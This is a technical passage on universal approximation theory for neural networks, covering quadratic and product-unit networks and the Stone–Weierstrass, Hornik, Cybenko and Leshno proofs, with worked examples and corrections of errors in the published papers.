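If we remove the constant 1 from a quadratic network but keep the weighted sums of inputs, every output is zero when all inputs are zero, whatever the weights. The family therefore fails Stone's condition of vanishing nowhere. The network can still produce every monomial of degree 1 or more, because a layer can carry low-degree monomials forward through its weighted sum. Adding a constant to the final output therefore restores every polynomial.

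The restriction is more severe when the layers contain only products. Usevich and colleagues study networks that alternate weighted sums with an activation function that raises each unit to a fixed power. Without biases, every monomial in the output of such a network has the same degree. With one squaring layer, only x², xy and y² can appear, so the output is the same at (x, y) and (−x, −y), and the network, like the even polynomials, cannot separate these points. No bias-free network of this kind can produce x² + x⁴ at any depth, because the two terms have different degrees.

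One can restore the lower degrees by treating the constant as an extra input that always equals 1 and giving each layer one unit that passes it on. Squaring leaves this unit's value unchanged because 1² = 1. Multiplying by it raises a monomial's degree without changing its value, so x becomes x·1, a product of two inputs. Usevich and colleagues prove that networks with biases correspond one to one to networks without biases that have such an input. The induction above uses the constant in the same way whenever a monomial has too few factors to split in two.

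### Peri and colleagues' reduced weight scheme

A quadratic layer with N inputs and N outputs has N(N + 1)/2 products, and each output has a weight for every product. For N = 100, that makes 505,000 product weights, compared with 10,100 weights, including biases, in an ordinary layer. Peri and colleagues aimed to keep the products while training far fewer parameters.

Their method comes from a way of rewriting ordinary weights. Consider a layer with one input, one output and the weight w, and put w into the matrix

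( λ  0 )
( w  μ )

The numbers λ and μ are the eigenvalues of this matrix, meaning that the matrix multiplies certain vectors, its eigenvectors, by exactly these factors. The vector (1, φ) is an eigenvector for λ if w + μφ = λφ, that is, if w = (λ − μ)φ. The same calculation for a whole layer gives

wₖᵢ = (λᵢ − μₖ)φₖᵢ

with one λ for each input, one μ for each output and one φ for each connection. Peri and colleagues call this the spectral parametrization, because the set of eigenvalues of a matrix is its spectrum.

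To extend the formula to products, they number the pairs (i, j) and treat each product xᵢxⱼ as if it were an input of its own. The product weights become

vₖᵢⱼ = (λᵢⱼ − μₖ)φₖᵢⱼ

The φₖᵢⱼ stay fixed at their random starting values. Training adjusts one λ for each pair and one μ for each output, and the weighted sums of inputs remain fully trainable. A layer with N inputs and N outputs then has 3N²/2 + 5N/2 trainable numbers, or 15,250 for N = 100.

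Peri and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, this scaling is the most favourable among existing networks of this type. They compare their network with a design that forms K products, each of two weighted sums of the inputs, and has 3NK + N trainable parameters. They set K = N, which gives 30,100 parameters for N = 100. But K can be chosen freely, and K = 50 gives 15,100, slightly fewer than their own network has.

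The saving also applies only to the trainable parameters. For N = 100, there are still 505,000 frozen φₖᵢⱼ. The network has to store them and multiply by them every time it computes an output, so the arithmetic still grows as N³.

### The ladder

With the φₖᵢⱼ frozen, we cannot simply make one unit output x² and its neighbour output x, because giving the product x·x a nonzero λ makes it appear in every output whose μ is zero. Peri and colleagues therefore prove universality by adding one monomial at a time.

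In the first step of the ladder for one variable, the inputs are 1 and x, the layer has three outputs, and the only active product is x². Suppose that its frozen weights in the three outputs are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.8. The weights on 1 and x are free, so choose

y₀ = 1 + 0.3x²
y₁ = x − 0.5x²
y₂ = 0.8x²

If we write the coefficients of 1, x and x² as the rows of a 3 × 3 matrix, every entry below the diagonal is zero and every entry on it is nonzero. A triangular matrix of this kind is always invertible, which means that we can recover 1, x and x² from the outputs:

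x² = 1.25y₂
x = y₁ + 0.625y₂
1 = y₀ − 0.375y₂

The next layer performs this recovery with its weighted sums. The network then has 1, x and x², and can build x³ = x·x². The construction fails only if a frozen weight in the last output is exactly zero, which has probability 0 when the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

With several variables, the construction starts from 1, x₁, …, xₙ, and each step multiplies two monomials the network already has to produce a new one. After C(n + m, n) − n − 1 steps, the network has every monomial of degree up to m. The theorem of Peri and colleagues follows from this. It states that the functions these restricted networks compute are dense in the continuous functions on any compact set.

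Each step takes two layers, one to add a monomial and one to undo the mixing. The second layer must turn off all the products, which the reduced scheme allows because setting every λᵢⱼ and μₖ to zero makes every product weight zero. For two variables and degree 4, the ladder has 12 steps and 24 layers, whereas the induction with free weights needs two layers.

The undoing layers turn out to be unnecessary. If the weights are free, this is easy to see, because products of the mixed outputs contain the same information as products of monomials. In the example above,

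x³ = x·x² = (y₁ + 0.625y₂)·1.25y₂ = 1.25y₁y₂ + 0.78125y₂²

so the next layer can form x³ directly from y₁ and y₂.

In the reduced scheme, we can switch on all the products at once, so that each output is a random mixture of them. If the layer has at least as many outputs as there are monomials to keep, the mixtures determine all of these monomials with probability 1, and the next layer can multiply the mixtures. A final layer with a single output has one λ for each product, so we can choose each product's weight freely. A reduced network with one output therefore also reaches degree 2ᴸ with L layers. The ladder is easier to check by hand, but it makes the reduced scheme look much less efficient than it is.

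### What training found

Peri and colleagues warn that their construction "does not necessarily reflect the configuration produced by an optimization process". They don't consider this a limitation, since their aim was to show that suitable weights exist. The same polynomial can be written in many equivalent ways, so training is unlikely to find the weights used in the proof. Some monomials are also hard to learn through training even when the network can represent them.

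In one experiment, they fit the worked polynomial x⁴ + y⁴ + 2x²y² − 2x² from examples. The network had two inputs, 20 units in the middle and one output, with two quadratic layers in the reduced scheme. They trained it with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The average absolute error on test inputs was 9.5 × 10⁻⁶.

This network can represent its target exactly. If the first layer gives the product xy zero weight, two of its units can compute different linear combinations of x² and y². The target is a polynomial of degree 2 in those combinations, and the single output can give their products any weights. The experiment therefore tests whether training gets close to an exact solution, which it does. It does not test how well quadratic networks approximate functions that are not polynomials.

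The network's output is a polynomial of degree at most 4, and so is its difference from the target. Polynomials of bounded degree cannot have arbitrarily narrow spikes, so if the average error over the whole region is tiny, the largest error is also small. This does not hold for functions in general, which can have a small average error and still have a large error on a narrow spike.

A second fit used measurements from an electronic circuit that produces sharp spikes like those of a nerve cell. The network had 20 layers, counting input and output, with 20 units in each hidden layer, and the average absolute error was 8 × 10⁻³ on rescaled data. This version left out the products of a unit with itself, but it can still build every monomial, since one layer can copy x into two units and the next can multiply the copies.

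In the remaining experiments, Peri and colleagues compared three kinds of single layer on image classification, training three copies of each on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The reduced quadratic layer matched the quadratic layer with free weights and trained more stably, and both did better than the ordinary layer. But both quadratic layers are much larger. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and there are 10 digits, so an ordinary layer has 7,850 trainable parameters, while the reduced quadratic layer has about 316,000 and the one with free weights about 3.1 million. The reduced layer has about as many trainable parameters as an ordinary layer only when it has about as many outputs as inputs.

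On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a reduced quadratic network also did better than an ordinary ReLU network with layers of the same shape. So did a version of the image network MLP-Mixer in which Peri and colleagues replaced the ordinary layers with quadratic ones. This version also seemed less prone to overfitting the training images. The comparisons are plots of training runs, and they do not show whether products are a better use of a given number of weights, because a quadratic layer has more weights than an ordinary layer of the same shape.

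### Earlier proofs

Peri and colleagues write that they know of no earlier formal proof of universality for quadratic layers with free weights, but *Universal Approximation with Quadratic Deep Networks* (Fan, Xiong and Wang, 2018) gives one for closely related networks. Its units multiply two weighted sums, add a weighted sum of squares and a constant, and then apply ReLU. Despite the ReLU, two units can together pass any number on unchanged, because t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t).

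Their proof builds polynomials from factors instead of monomials. Every real polynomial of one variable is a constant times a product of factors like x − a and x² + bx + c. The first layer computes the factors, and each later layer multiplies them in pairs. A polynomial of degree N takes about log₂ N layers with at most N units each, or 2N if we count both ReLU units. This is efficient for one variable, but polynomials of several variables do not generally factor in this way. For example, x² + y² is not a product of two real weighted sums, because such a product is zero along a line and x² + y² is zero only at the origin.

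To handle several variables, Fan and colleagues turn to Kolmogorov's theorem, which writes a continuous function of n variables as

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = the sum over i = 1, …, 2n + 1 of gᵢ(hᵢ₁(x₁) + … + hᵢₙ(xₙ))

They approximate each one-variable function by a polynomial. This proves universality but brings back Hornik and colleagues' objection to Kolmogorov's construction, since the functions gᵢ are unknown. The induction on monomials avoids this objection.

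Fan and colleagues also tested whether training could find their factors. They drew 100 samples of (x² + 1)(x − 1)(x² + 1.7x + 1.2) between −1 and 0 and trained a small network from several random starting points. Its average error was below 0.0051, and the three factors it learned were approximately

1.012x² + 0.020x + 1.004
0.008x² + 0.998x − 1.002
1.011x² + 1.704x + 1.189

These are close to the true factors. But Fan and colleagues had built in most of the proof's structure by fixing the connections that multiply the factors together, so training only had to find the factors.

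### Multiplication in neural networks since the 1960s

The idea of feeding products into a network is much older than these proofs. Giles and Maxwell (1987) report in *Learning, invariance, and generalization in high-order neural networks* that Minsky and Papert had already studied units with products of any number of inputs. Minsky and Papert concluded that such units were impractical because the number of products grows too quickly, and that units without products were too limited to be of much interest. In *Hadamard product in deep learning*, Chrysos, Wu and colleagues (2025) trace another early line of work to the Group Method of Data Handling, which fitted quadratic polynomials to data and limited the number of weights by fixing in advance which inputs to multiply.

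Sigma-pi units, which appeared in 1986, multiply the inputs within each of several groups and then take a weighted sum of the products. In a group of two inputs, one can act as a gate for the other. A value of 0 blocks the other input, and a value of 1 passes it through unchanged.

In the exclusive-or problem, with inputs of 1 or −1, the correct answer is 1 when the inputs agree and −1 when they differ. No weighted sum of the two inputs gets all four cases right, but their product x₁x₂ does. Giles and Maxwell showed that a unit with this product learned the problem in a single pass over the four examples, while training a hidden unit took thousands of passes.

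Product units, described in *Product Units*, followed in 1989. Each unit raises its inputs to trainable powers and multiplies the results, so it can learn any monomial, including its degree. Also in 1989, Hornik and colleagues used sigma-pi networks in their universality proof. *The Stone-Weierstrass theorem and its application to neural networks* (Cotter, 1990) presents several kinds of network designed to satisfy Stone's conditions, one of them based on polynomials.

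Later designs were mostly meant to reach high degrees without a weight for every monomial. Pi-sigma networks, from 1991, multiply J weighted sums of the inputs, which gives degree J with only J(n + 1) weights per output. As explained above, one such product cannot equal x² + y², so a general polynomial needs a sum of several products.

Π-nets, from 2020, compute a polynomial step by step. Each step multiplies a weighted sum of the original inputs by a weighted sum of the previous step's results, which raises the degree by one. Chrysos and colleagues explain that the number of weights therefore grows in proportion to the degree, and that stacking several blocks of these steps multiplies their degrees. Engineers usually also put activation functions between the blocks to keep training stable.

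Products are now common in networks that people don't usually call polynomial. Gated linear units multiply one weighted sum by an activation function applied to another. Attention, the central operation in current language models, multiplies together weighted sums of different parts of the input.

Product units themselves have had less success, which *Modeling Nonlinear Feature Interactions with Product-Unit Residual Networks* (2026) attributes to difficulties in training and sensitivity to the starting weights. Its network, PURe, adds each layer's input back to its output, a standard way to stabilise training. Implementations usually compute the product by adding logarithms, which also restricts the inputs to positive numbers, but *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) notes that complex numbers can remove this restriction.

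## One hidden layer: getting round the lack of multiplication

Networks that can multiply satisfy Stone's conditions almost automatically. An ordinary one-hidden-layer network only adds up its units, and for S-shaped activation functions the product of two units is not a finite sum of units. In 1989 Hornik and colleagues got round this by using cosines, because a product of cosines can be written as a sum of cosines. They then approximated the cosines with sums of S-shaped units. Cybenko's proof, published the same year, doesn't need products.

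### Why sums of S-shaped units are not an algebra

*Multiplicative nets*, a page of notes from the Bowdoin course, says it is "not easy to see" whether one-hidden-layer networks form an algebra. For S-shaped activation functions, we can settle the question by looking at how the networks behave far from the origin.

Let σ be any activation function that tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. The product σ(x)σ(y) then tends to 1 far out in the upper right quadrant of the plane and to 0 far out in the other three.

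Suppose we follow any weighted sum of units σ(w·x + b) outwards in two opposite directions, avoiding the finitely many directions parallel to a line w·x + b = 0. A unit with nonzero w tends to 1 in one direction and to 0 in the other, so its two limits add up to 1. A unit with w = 0 is constant. The network's two limits therefore add up to the same number c for every such pair of directions. But the limits of σ(x)σ(y) add up to 1 for upper right and lower left, and to 0 for upper left and lower right. If a network stays within ε of the product everywhere, c must be within 2ε of both 1 and 0, so ε is at least ¼.

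No finite sum of units therefore comes closer than ¼ to σ(x)σ(y) over the whole plane. *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (2023) proves a more general result of this kind for a class of activation functions: for every distance d, some network with two hidden layers is at least d away from every one-hidden-layer network of any width. The argument fails on a compact set because it needs points arbitrarily far out. Sums of units do approximate the product to any accuracy there, but the proof is indirect.

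### Allowing products

Hornik and colleagues start with sigma-pi networks, which multiply units before adding them:

f(x) = the sum over j of βⱼ · G(Aⱼ₁(x)) · G(Aⱼ₂(x)) · …

Each A(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, G is the activation function, and the number of factors can vary from term to term. Ordinary one-hidden-layer networks are the special case with one factor per term.

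Suppose that G is continuous and not constant. Then Stone's three conditions hold on every compact set:

- **Algebra.** If we multiply two such networks out, every term is again a product of units with a constant in front. Sums and constant multiples are immediate.
- **Separating points.** Since G is not constant, there are numbers a and b with G(a) ≠ G(b). Given two different points x and y, we can choose the weights and bias so that A(x) = a and A(y) = b, and the unit G(A) then takes different values at the two points.
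- **Vanishing nowhere.** Choose a number c with G(c) ≠ 0. A unit with zero weights and bias c returns G(c) everywhere.

By Stone's theorem, sigma-pi networks are dense for every continuous, nonconstant G. This weak condition on G is enough because the networks can multiply. Even G(t) = t qualifies, in which case the networks are polynomials and the result is Weierstrass's theorem in several variables.

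### Turning products into sums

To get rid of the multiplications, Hornik and colleagues take G to be the cosine and use the identity

cos a · cos b = ½ cos(a + b) + ½ cos(a − b)

If a and b are weighted sums of the inputs plus constants, so are a + b and a − b. Since cos a cos b = ½ cos(a + b) + ½ cos(a − b), the product of two cosine units is a weighted sum of two cosine units. Multiplying by a third cosine gives four units, and a product of r cosines becomes a sum of 2ʳ⁻¹ units, each with weight 1/2ʳ⁻¹. Every sigma-pi network of cosines is thus an ordinary one-hidden-layer network of cosines, so the one-hidden-layer networks are dense too.

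The 1989 paper prints the right-hand side as cos(a + b) − cos(a − b), which gives 0 instead of 1 at a = b = 0. Berzal (2026) repeats the error in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*. The proof still holds because it only needs the product to be some weighted sum of cosines.

Cybenko also points out that networks of sine and cosine units, or of exponential units, are dense by a direct application of Stone–Weierstrass. But hardly anyone used such units in 1989, when the usual choice was an S-shaped function, so the proof still has to get from cosines to S-shaped functions.

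### Building a cosine from an S-shaped function

Hornik and colleagues define a squashing function as one that never decreases, tends to 0 as its input goes to minus infinity, and tends to 1 as its input goes to infinity. It may have jumps, like the threshold function, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise.

In 1988 Ronald Gallant and Halbert White had introduced a squashing function with a piece of a cosine wave in the middle. This "cosine squasher" is

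- F(t) = 0 for t below −π/2
- F(t) = (1 + sin t)/2 for t between −π/2 and π/2
- F(t) = 1 for t above π/2

Two shifted copies of F and a constant give one full wave of the cosine. For t between −π and π,

cos t = 2F(t + π/2) − 2F(t − π/2) − 1

When t is between −π and 0, the second copy is still 0 and the first gives 2F(t + π/2) = 1 + sin(t + π/2) = 1 + cos t, so the total is (1 + cos t) − 1 = cos t. When t is between 0 and π, the first copy has reached 1 and contributes 2, while the second subtracts 1 − cos t, so the total is 2 − (1 − cos t) − 1 = cos t.

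Outside this interval the formula equals −1, but we can extend it by adding one more copy of F for each further rise or fall of the wave. Any bounded interval needs only finitely many copies. The proof uses compactness a second time here, because on a compact set of inputs the argument of every cosine unit stays within some bounded interval.

### One product worked by hand

Take cos(x)cos(y) on the square where x and y both lie between −π/2 and π/2. By the identity, it equals ½cos(x + y) + ½cos(x − y). On this square x + y and x − y both lie between −π and π, so we can replace each cosine by its two copies of F:

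cos(x)cos(y) = F(x + y + π/2) − F(x + y − π/2) + F(x − y + π/2) − F(x − y − π/2) − 1

This is a network with one hidden layer of five units, one of which has zero input weights and supplies the −1. It never multiplies inputs or units together. At x = y = π/3, for example, the other four units return 1, 0.75, 1 and 0, so the total is 1 − 0.75 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 0.25, which matches the true value of ½ · ½.

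The formula is exact on the square but not outside it. At x = y = π the product of the cosines is 1, but the network returns 0. On the larger square from −π to π, x + y and x − y range from −2π to 2π, so the same method needs eight copies of F.

### Replacing F by any other squashing function

So far the proof covers only one peculiar activation function. Hornik and colleagues extend it to every squashing function Ψ by showing that weighted sums of shifted and stretched copies of Ψ can approximate F uniformly on the whole number line.

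We choose a number Q and approximate F by a staircase with steps of height 1/Q. Let r₁, r₂, … be the points where F reaches the heights 1/Q, 2/Q and so on, and let M be large enough that Ψ is almost 0 at −M and almost 1 at M. We give the jth unit an output weight of 1/Q, and set its input weight and bias so that the input to Ψ goes from −M at rⱼ to M at rⱼ₊₁. The unit then forms one step of the staircase, with nearly all of the rise between rⱼ and rⱼ₊₁.

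Between rⱼ and rⱼ₊₁, the earlier units have finished rising and add up to about (j − 1)/Q. The later units contribute almost nothing, and the jth contributes between 0 and 1/Q. So the staircase is between about (j − 1)/Q and j/Q, while F is between j/Q and (j + 1)/Q. The error is at most about 2/Q, whatever Ψ does in the middle of its rise. (The 1989 paper has M and −M the wrong way round, which would make the staircase go down.)

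This completes the proof for continuous targets. Stone's theorem gives a sum of cosine units close to the target. We write each cosine in terms of F, and approximate each F by a staircase of units Ψ. The total error is at most the sum of the individual errors, each multiplied by the size of its output weight, and we can make it as small as we like.

The resulting network can be much larger than necessary. Suppose we want to approximate cos(x)cos(y) on the small square to within 0.1, using the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) for Ψ. There are four copies of F, so we allow each an error of 0.025. The construction then requires Q = 81, which means 80 units for each copy and 320 in total, with input weights of up to about 700. But the sigmoid itself looks a lot like F. If we replace F(t) with the sigmoid of 2.4t in the four-unit formula, the error is largest at the centre of the square, where it is about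 0.09. Four units with modest weights are therefore enough.

### What the 1989 theorem covers

By the theorem, one-hidden-layer networks with any squashing function Ψ can uniformly approximate every continuous function on any compact set. Since Ψ may have jumps, this includes networks of threshold units. These networks are discontinuous, but their jumps can be made small enough to meet any tolerance.

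The theorem also covers measurable functions, a class that includes nearly every function except those deliberately constructed to fall outside it. The guarantee for this class is weaker. For every measurable target, every probability distribution over the inputs and every ε > 0, there is a network whose error is at most ε except on a set of inputs with probability less than ε. The inputs don't have to lie in a compact set.

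For example, let f equal 1 at every rational number between 0 and 1, and 0 at every other number in the interval. This function is discontinuous everywhere, and no network with a continuous activation function approximates it uniformly with an error below ½. But a number drawn uniformly from the interval is rational with probability 0, so the network that always returns 0 is a perfect approximation in this sense.

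The proof for measurable targets adds two steps to the continuous case. First, every measurable function agrees with some continuous function to within ε, except on a set of small probability. Second, some compact set contains all but a small part of the probability, so we can apply the uniform result there and ignore the error elsewhere. The network depends on the distribution, and a different distribution may put all its probability where the network is wrong.

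Hornik and colleagues also extend the results to several outputs and more hidden layers. They conclude that failures in applications must have other causes, such as poor training or too few units.

### Cybenko's proof by contradiction

Cybenko considers continuous functions σ that tend to 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and works on the unit cube, where every input lies between 0 and 1. His proof assumes the networks are not dense and derives a contradiction.

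If a collection of arrows from the origin fails to span three-dimensional space, they all lie in some plane, and some nonzero arrow is perpendicular to all of them. The Hahn–Banach theorem gives the corresponding fact for spaces of functions. If the networks are not dense, there is a nonzero "measurement" that assigns a number to every continuous function, preserves sums and constant multiples, and assigns 0 to every network. By a theorem of Frigyes Riesz, every such measurement is integration against a signed measure μ, which spreads positive and negative weight over the cube. The integral of a function against μ is the weighted total of its values.

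Straight lines on the unit interval, which are the networks with σ(t) = t, are an example. They are not dense, and we can prove this with the measure that puts weight 1 at x = 0, −2 at x = ½ and 1 at x = 1. For every straight line N, N(0) − 2N(½) + N(1) = 0, but for x² the same sum is 0 − ½ + 1 = ½. If a line is within ε of x² everywhere, the two sums differ by at most 4ε, so ε is at least 1/8. This is the same bound we found for straight lines at the start.

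Cybenko calls σ discriminatory if the only signed measure that integrates every unit σ(w·x + b) to zero is the zero measure. If σ is continuous and discriminatory, the networks are dense, because otherwise there would be a nonzero μ that integrates every unit to zero, which the definition rules out.

What remains is to show that every continuous S-shaped σ is discriminatory. Suppose that μ integrates every unit to zero.

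**Steep units.** Consider the units σ(λ(w·x + b) + c) as λ grows. They tend to 1 on one side of the plane w·x + b = 0 and to 0 on the other, while on the plane itself they stay at σ(c). Since all these functions are bounded by the same number, the integral of the limit is the limit of the integrals, which is 0. Hence

μ(side) + σ(c)·μ(plane) = 0

for every c. Because σ takes more than one value, this forces both μ(plane) and μ(side) to be zero. If μ had only positive weights, we would be finished, because some half-space contains the whole cube. With signed weights, positive and negative parts could still cancel.

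The region between two parallel planes is the difference of two half-spaces, so it also has measure zero. If we cut the cube into thin slabs perpendicular to w, cos(w·x) is almost constant on each one, so a function with one value per slab approximates it uniformly. Such functions integrate to zero, so cos(w·x) does too, and so does sin(w·x) by the same argument.

**Waves.** The integrals of these waves against μ are zero for every w. These integrals give the Fourier transform of μ, so the transform is zero everywhere, and a measure with zero Fourier transform is itself zero. This also follows from the previous proof, which showed that weighted sums of sines and cosines are dense. Since they all integrate to zero against μ, so does every continuous function.

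Cybenko's published argument contained an error in the slab step. It relied on the false claim that functions with finitely many steps can uniformly approximate every bounded function on the whole number line, as Cybenko (1992) explains in *Correction Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. A sine wave is a counterexample, since finitely many intervals can't follow its infinitely many oscillations. The repair is to use only the bounded interval of values that w·x takes on the cube. Raymond Melton found the error and supplied his own proof.

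### What each proof gives

Both proofs use step functions and waves (sines and cosines). Hornik and colleagues approximate waves with sums of steps, and the target function with sums of waves. Cybenko shows that a measure that integrates every step function to zero must also integrate every wave to zero, and therefore every continuous function.

The two theorems cover different activation functions. Cybenko's requires σ to be continuous but lets it decrease in places, so it can overshoot 1 before settling back. If σ has jumps, Cybenko's theorem gives a small average error instead of a small error at every point. The theorem of Hornik and colleagues allows jumps but requires that σ never decrease. Hornik reused Cybenko's notion of a discriminatory function in 1991, proving that every bounded, nonconstant function is discriminatory, S-shaped or not. Berzal goes through this proof.

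Neither proof gives weights we could use in practice. Cybenko's proof never constructs a network, so it doesn't show how many units are needed. The proof by Hornik and colleagues becomes explicit once we have a sum of cosines, but Stone's theorem guarantees only that a suitable sum exists. We could compute one from the Fourier series of a sufficiently smooth target, but we would need to know the target everywhere, and training provides only a finite number of examples.

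Funahashi's proof, also from 1989, is closer to a construction. As Berzal presents it, the proof writes a smoothed version of the target as an integral over waves. The difference of two shifted copies of the activation function is a bump, and each wave is an integral over shifted bumps. Replacing the integrals with sums over a fine grid then gives a finite network. The construction still requires a known target, and the grid becomes enormous when there are many inputs.

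Proofs get simpler if the network has more layers. *An elementary proof of a universal approximation theorem* (Monico, 2024) uses only undergraduate analysis to prove density for networks with three hidden layers and a continuous, bounded, increasing activation function. Extra layers help because units can act on the outputs of other units. If u and v are sigmoid units with values close to 0 or 1, the sigmoid of 20(u + v) − 30 is close to 1 when both are close to 1 and close to 0 otherwise. It therefore approximates the product uv, which a single hidden layer has to imitate with sums.

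## Which activation functions work

The 1989 proofs cover activation functions that level off at 0 on one side and 1 on the other, and Hornik's 1991 theorem covers bounded ones. ReLU is unbounded, so these theorems apply to ReLU networks only indirectly, through the S-shaped function ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1). In 1993 Leshno and colleagues made such indirect arguments unnecessary by proving that one-hidden-layer networks are universal if and only if their activation function is not a polynomial.

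### The criterion

The theorem assumes very little about the activation function σ. It must be bounded on every bounded interval, which rules out functions like 1/t. It may have jumps, even infinitely many, but in any bounded interval we must be able to cover all the discontinuities with finitely many intervals whose total length is as small as we like. Every continuous function meets both conditions. For such σ, Leshno and colleagues proved the following:

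Networks with one hidden layer and activation function σ can uniformly approximate every continuous function on every compact set if and only if no polynomial equals σ almost everywhere.

"Almost everywhere" means everywhere except on a set of total length zero. For example, the function that equals t² except at t = 0, where it equals 1, is not a polynomial. But with one input, sums of its units are polynomials of degree at most 2 except at finitely many points, so it is no more useful than t². For continuous σ, the qualification makes no difference.

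Of the common activation functions Berzal lists, the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent, ReLU and softplus all allow universal approximation, and only the identity σ(t) = t does not. Leaky ReLU, which returns αt instead of 0 for negative t, allows it for every α except 1, where it becomes the identity.

### Why polynomials fail

Suppose σ(t) = t³. With one input, a unit computes

(wx + θ)³ = w³x³ + 3w²θx² + 3wθ²x + θ³

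where θ is the bias. This has degree at most 3 for every choice of w and θ, and adding units together does not raise the degree. Four units with different biases already produce every polynomial of degree at most 3, so a million cubic units can compute nothing that four cannot.

The same holds for any polynomial σ of degree k. On the interval from −1 to 1, every polynomial of degree at most k differs from xᵏ⁺¹ by at least 1/2ᵏ somewhere. For k = 2 this is the bound of 1/4 we found for x³ with a single quadratic layer, and the same argument about alternating signs proves the general bound. Any network with one layer of cubic units therefore differs from x⁴ by at least 1/8 somewhere on the interval.

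### From derivatives to powers

Now suppose that σ is smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order, and that it is not a polynomial. Take a network with one input and consider

[σ((w + h)x + θ) − σ(wx + θ)] / h

This is a network with two units, whose output weights are 1/h and −1/h. As h shrinks to zero, it converges to the derivative of σ(wx + θ) with respect to the weight w, which is

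x · σ′(wx + θ)

The convergence is uniform on every bounded interval, so networks can approximate this function to any accuracy. Differentiating with respect to the weight instead of the input produces the factor x.

Each further derivative brings out another factor. After k of them we have

xᵏ · σ⁽ᵏ⁾(wx + θ)

where σ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the kth derivative of σ. If we now set w = 0, only xᵏ · σ⁽ᵏ⁾(θ) remains, which is xᵏ times a constant. We can divide by the constant unless it is zero.

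For every k, some bias θ makes σ⁽ᵏ⁾(θ) nonzero, because otherwise σ would be a polynomial of degree less than k, which we have ruled out. One-hidden-layer networks can therefore approximate every power of x, hence every polynomial, and by Weierstrass's theorem every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval.

The proof uses the assumption that σ is not a polynomial only at this last step, and it allows a different bias θ for each power. This freedom matters for softplus, s(t) = log(1 + eᵗ), because its third derivative is zero at θ = 0, so units with zero bias do not yield x³ in this way. At θ = 1 the third derivative is about −0.091, so units with bias 1 do yield x³.

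We can also skip the intermediate derivatives and write down the network for xᵏ directly. For k = 2 it is

[σ(θ + hx) − 2σ(θ) + σ(θ − hx)] / h² ≈ σ″(θ) · x²

and in general k + 1 units are enough. Park and Wojtowytsch base an elementary proof on these differences for activation functions given by a power series that converges everywhere. Their printed formula has the wrong sign for odd k, which does no harm because the output weights can change sign too.

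### Softplus, worked by hand

Near zero, softplus has the expansion

s(t) = ln 2 + t/2 + t²/8 − t⁴/192 + …

Adding s(−t) cancels the odd powers, and the constant term is easy to subtract. With t = hx this gives

(4/h²) · [s(hx) + s(−hx) − 2 ln 2] ≈ x² − h²x⁴/24

Two softplus units and a constant approximate x². With h = 0.1, the output weights are 4/0.01 = 400. At x = 1, s(0.1) = 0.7443967 and s(−0.1) = 0.6443967, and the network returns 0.99958. Its error on [−1, 1] is about 0.0004.

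In exact arithmetic, we can make the error as small as we like by shrinking h. With h = 0.01 it should fall to about 0.000004, but the output weights rise to 40,000. The two units together contribute about 55,452, and the network subtracts a constant of nearly the same size to leave a number between 0 and 1.

Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, keeps about seven significant digits, so neighbouring numbers near 55,452 are 1/256, or about 0.004, apart. If the network adds the two units before subtracting the constant, its output can only be a multiple of 1/256. The rounding error is then roughly ten times the total error at h = 0.1, so making h smaller has made the network worse. At h = 0.1 the corresponding spacing is only 0.00006.

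Higher powers are more sensitive to rounding because the output weights for xᵏ grow like 1/hᵏ. For x⁴ with h = 0.1, the same method uses softplus units with output weights of up to 320,000. The largest contributions exceed 200,000, and single-precision numbers of that size are 1/64 apart. In exact arithmetic the error would be about 0.003, a fifth of that spacing.

Double precision, with about sixteen digits, delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Using more units with smaller weights works better. On the unit interval, 25 ReLU units can approximate x² with 25 straight pieces and an error of 0.0004, with no output weight above 0.08. The derivative argument is therefore useful as a proof but a poor way to build a network, because it uses few units at the expense of huge weights that nearly cancel.

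### Functions with corners and jumps

The derivative argument does not apply to ReLU, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. Leshno and colleagues solve this problem by averaging shifted copies of the activation function, which smooths out the corner.

For example, the average of ReLU(x − y) over all shifts y between −1 and 1 equals

(x + 1)²/4 for x between −1 and 1

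Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 2x + 1 gives x². The average is an integral, but averaging over finitely many evenly spaced shifts approximates it as closely as we like, and that finite average is a ReLU network. Softplus is also an average of shifted ReLUs, with shifts drawn from the logistic distribution, whose bell-shaped density is the derivative of the sigmoid.

In general, we choose a smooth function φ that is zero outside some bounded interval, and weight the shifts by φ:

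(σ∗φ)(x) = the integral of σ(x − y)φ(y) over all y

This function, called a convolution, is smooth even if σ is not. Finite sums of shifted units approximate it uniformly on bounded intervals, because the condition on the discontinuities of σ ensures that only a small fraction of the shifts can land near a jump. If σ∗φ is not a polynomial for at least one φ, the derivative argument applies to it and completes the proof.

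The alternative is that σ∗φ is a polynomial for every φ, and the proof must show that σ is then a polynomial too. Leshno and colleagues first show that a single number m bounds the degrees of all the polynomials σ∗φ. If we let φ shrink to an ever narrower spike of area 1, these polynomials converge to σ wherever σ is continuous. Limits of polynomials of degree at most m are also polynomials of degree at most m, so σ agrees with such a polynomial almost everywhere. Convergence without the degree bound would not be enough, because by Weierstrass's theorem every continuous function is a limit of polynomials.

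If σ has an ordinary jump, a shorter argument works. Suppose the jump is at 0 and w is positive and very small. On a bounded interval, wx stays close to 0, so σ(wx) is nearly constant on each side of the jump. Shifting and rescaling this output gives approximately a threshold function, and sums of threshold functions form staircases that approximate any continuous function of one variable.

### Several inputs

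Leshno and colleagues reduce the case of several inputs to the case of one. Any continuous function on a compact set has uniform approximations of the form

f₁(a₁·x) + f₂(a₂·x) + … + fᵣ(aᵣ·x)

in which each fᵢ is a continuous function of a single number, the weighted sum aᵢ·x. A one-input network can approximate each fᵢ, and adding these networks together gives one network with a single hidden layer. They regard finding a suitable sum as the harder half of the problem.

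For polynomials we can find the sum explicitly. Two examples are

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

x²y = [(x + y)³ − (x − y)³ − 2y³] / 6

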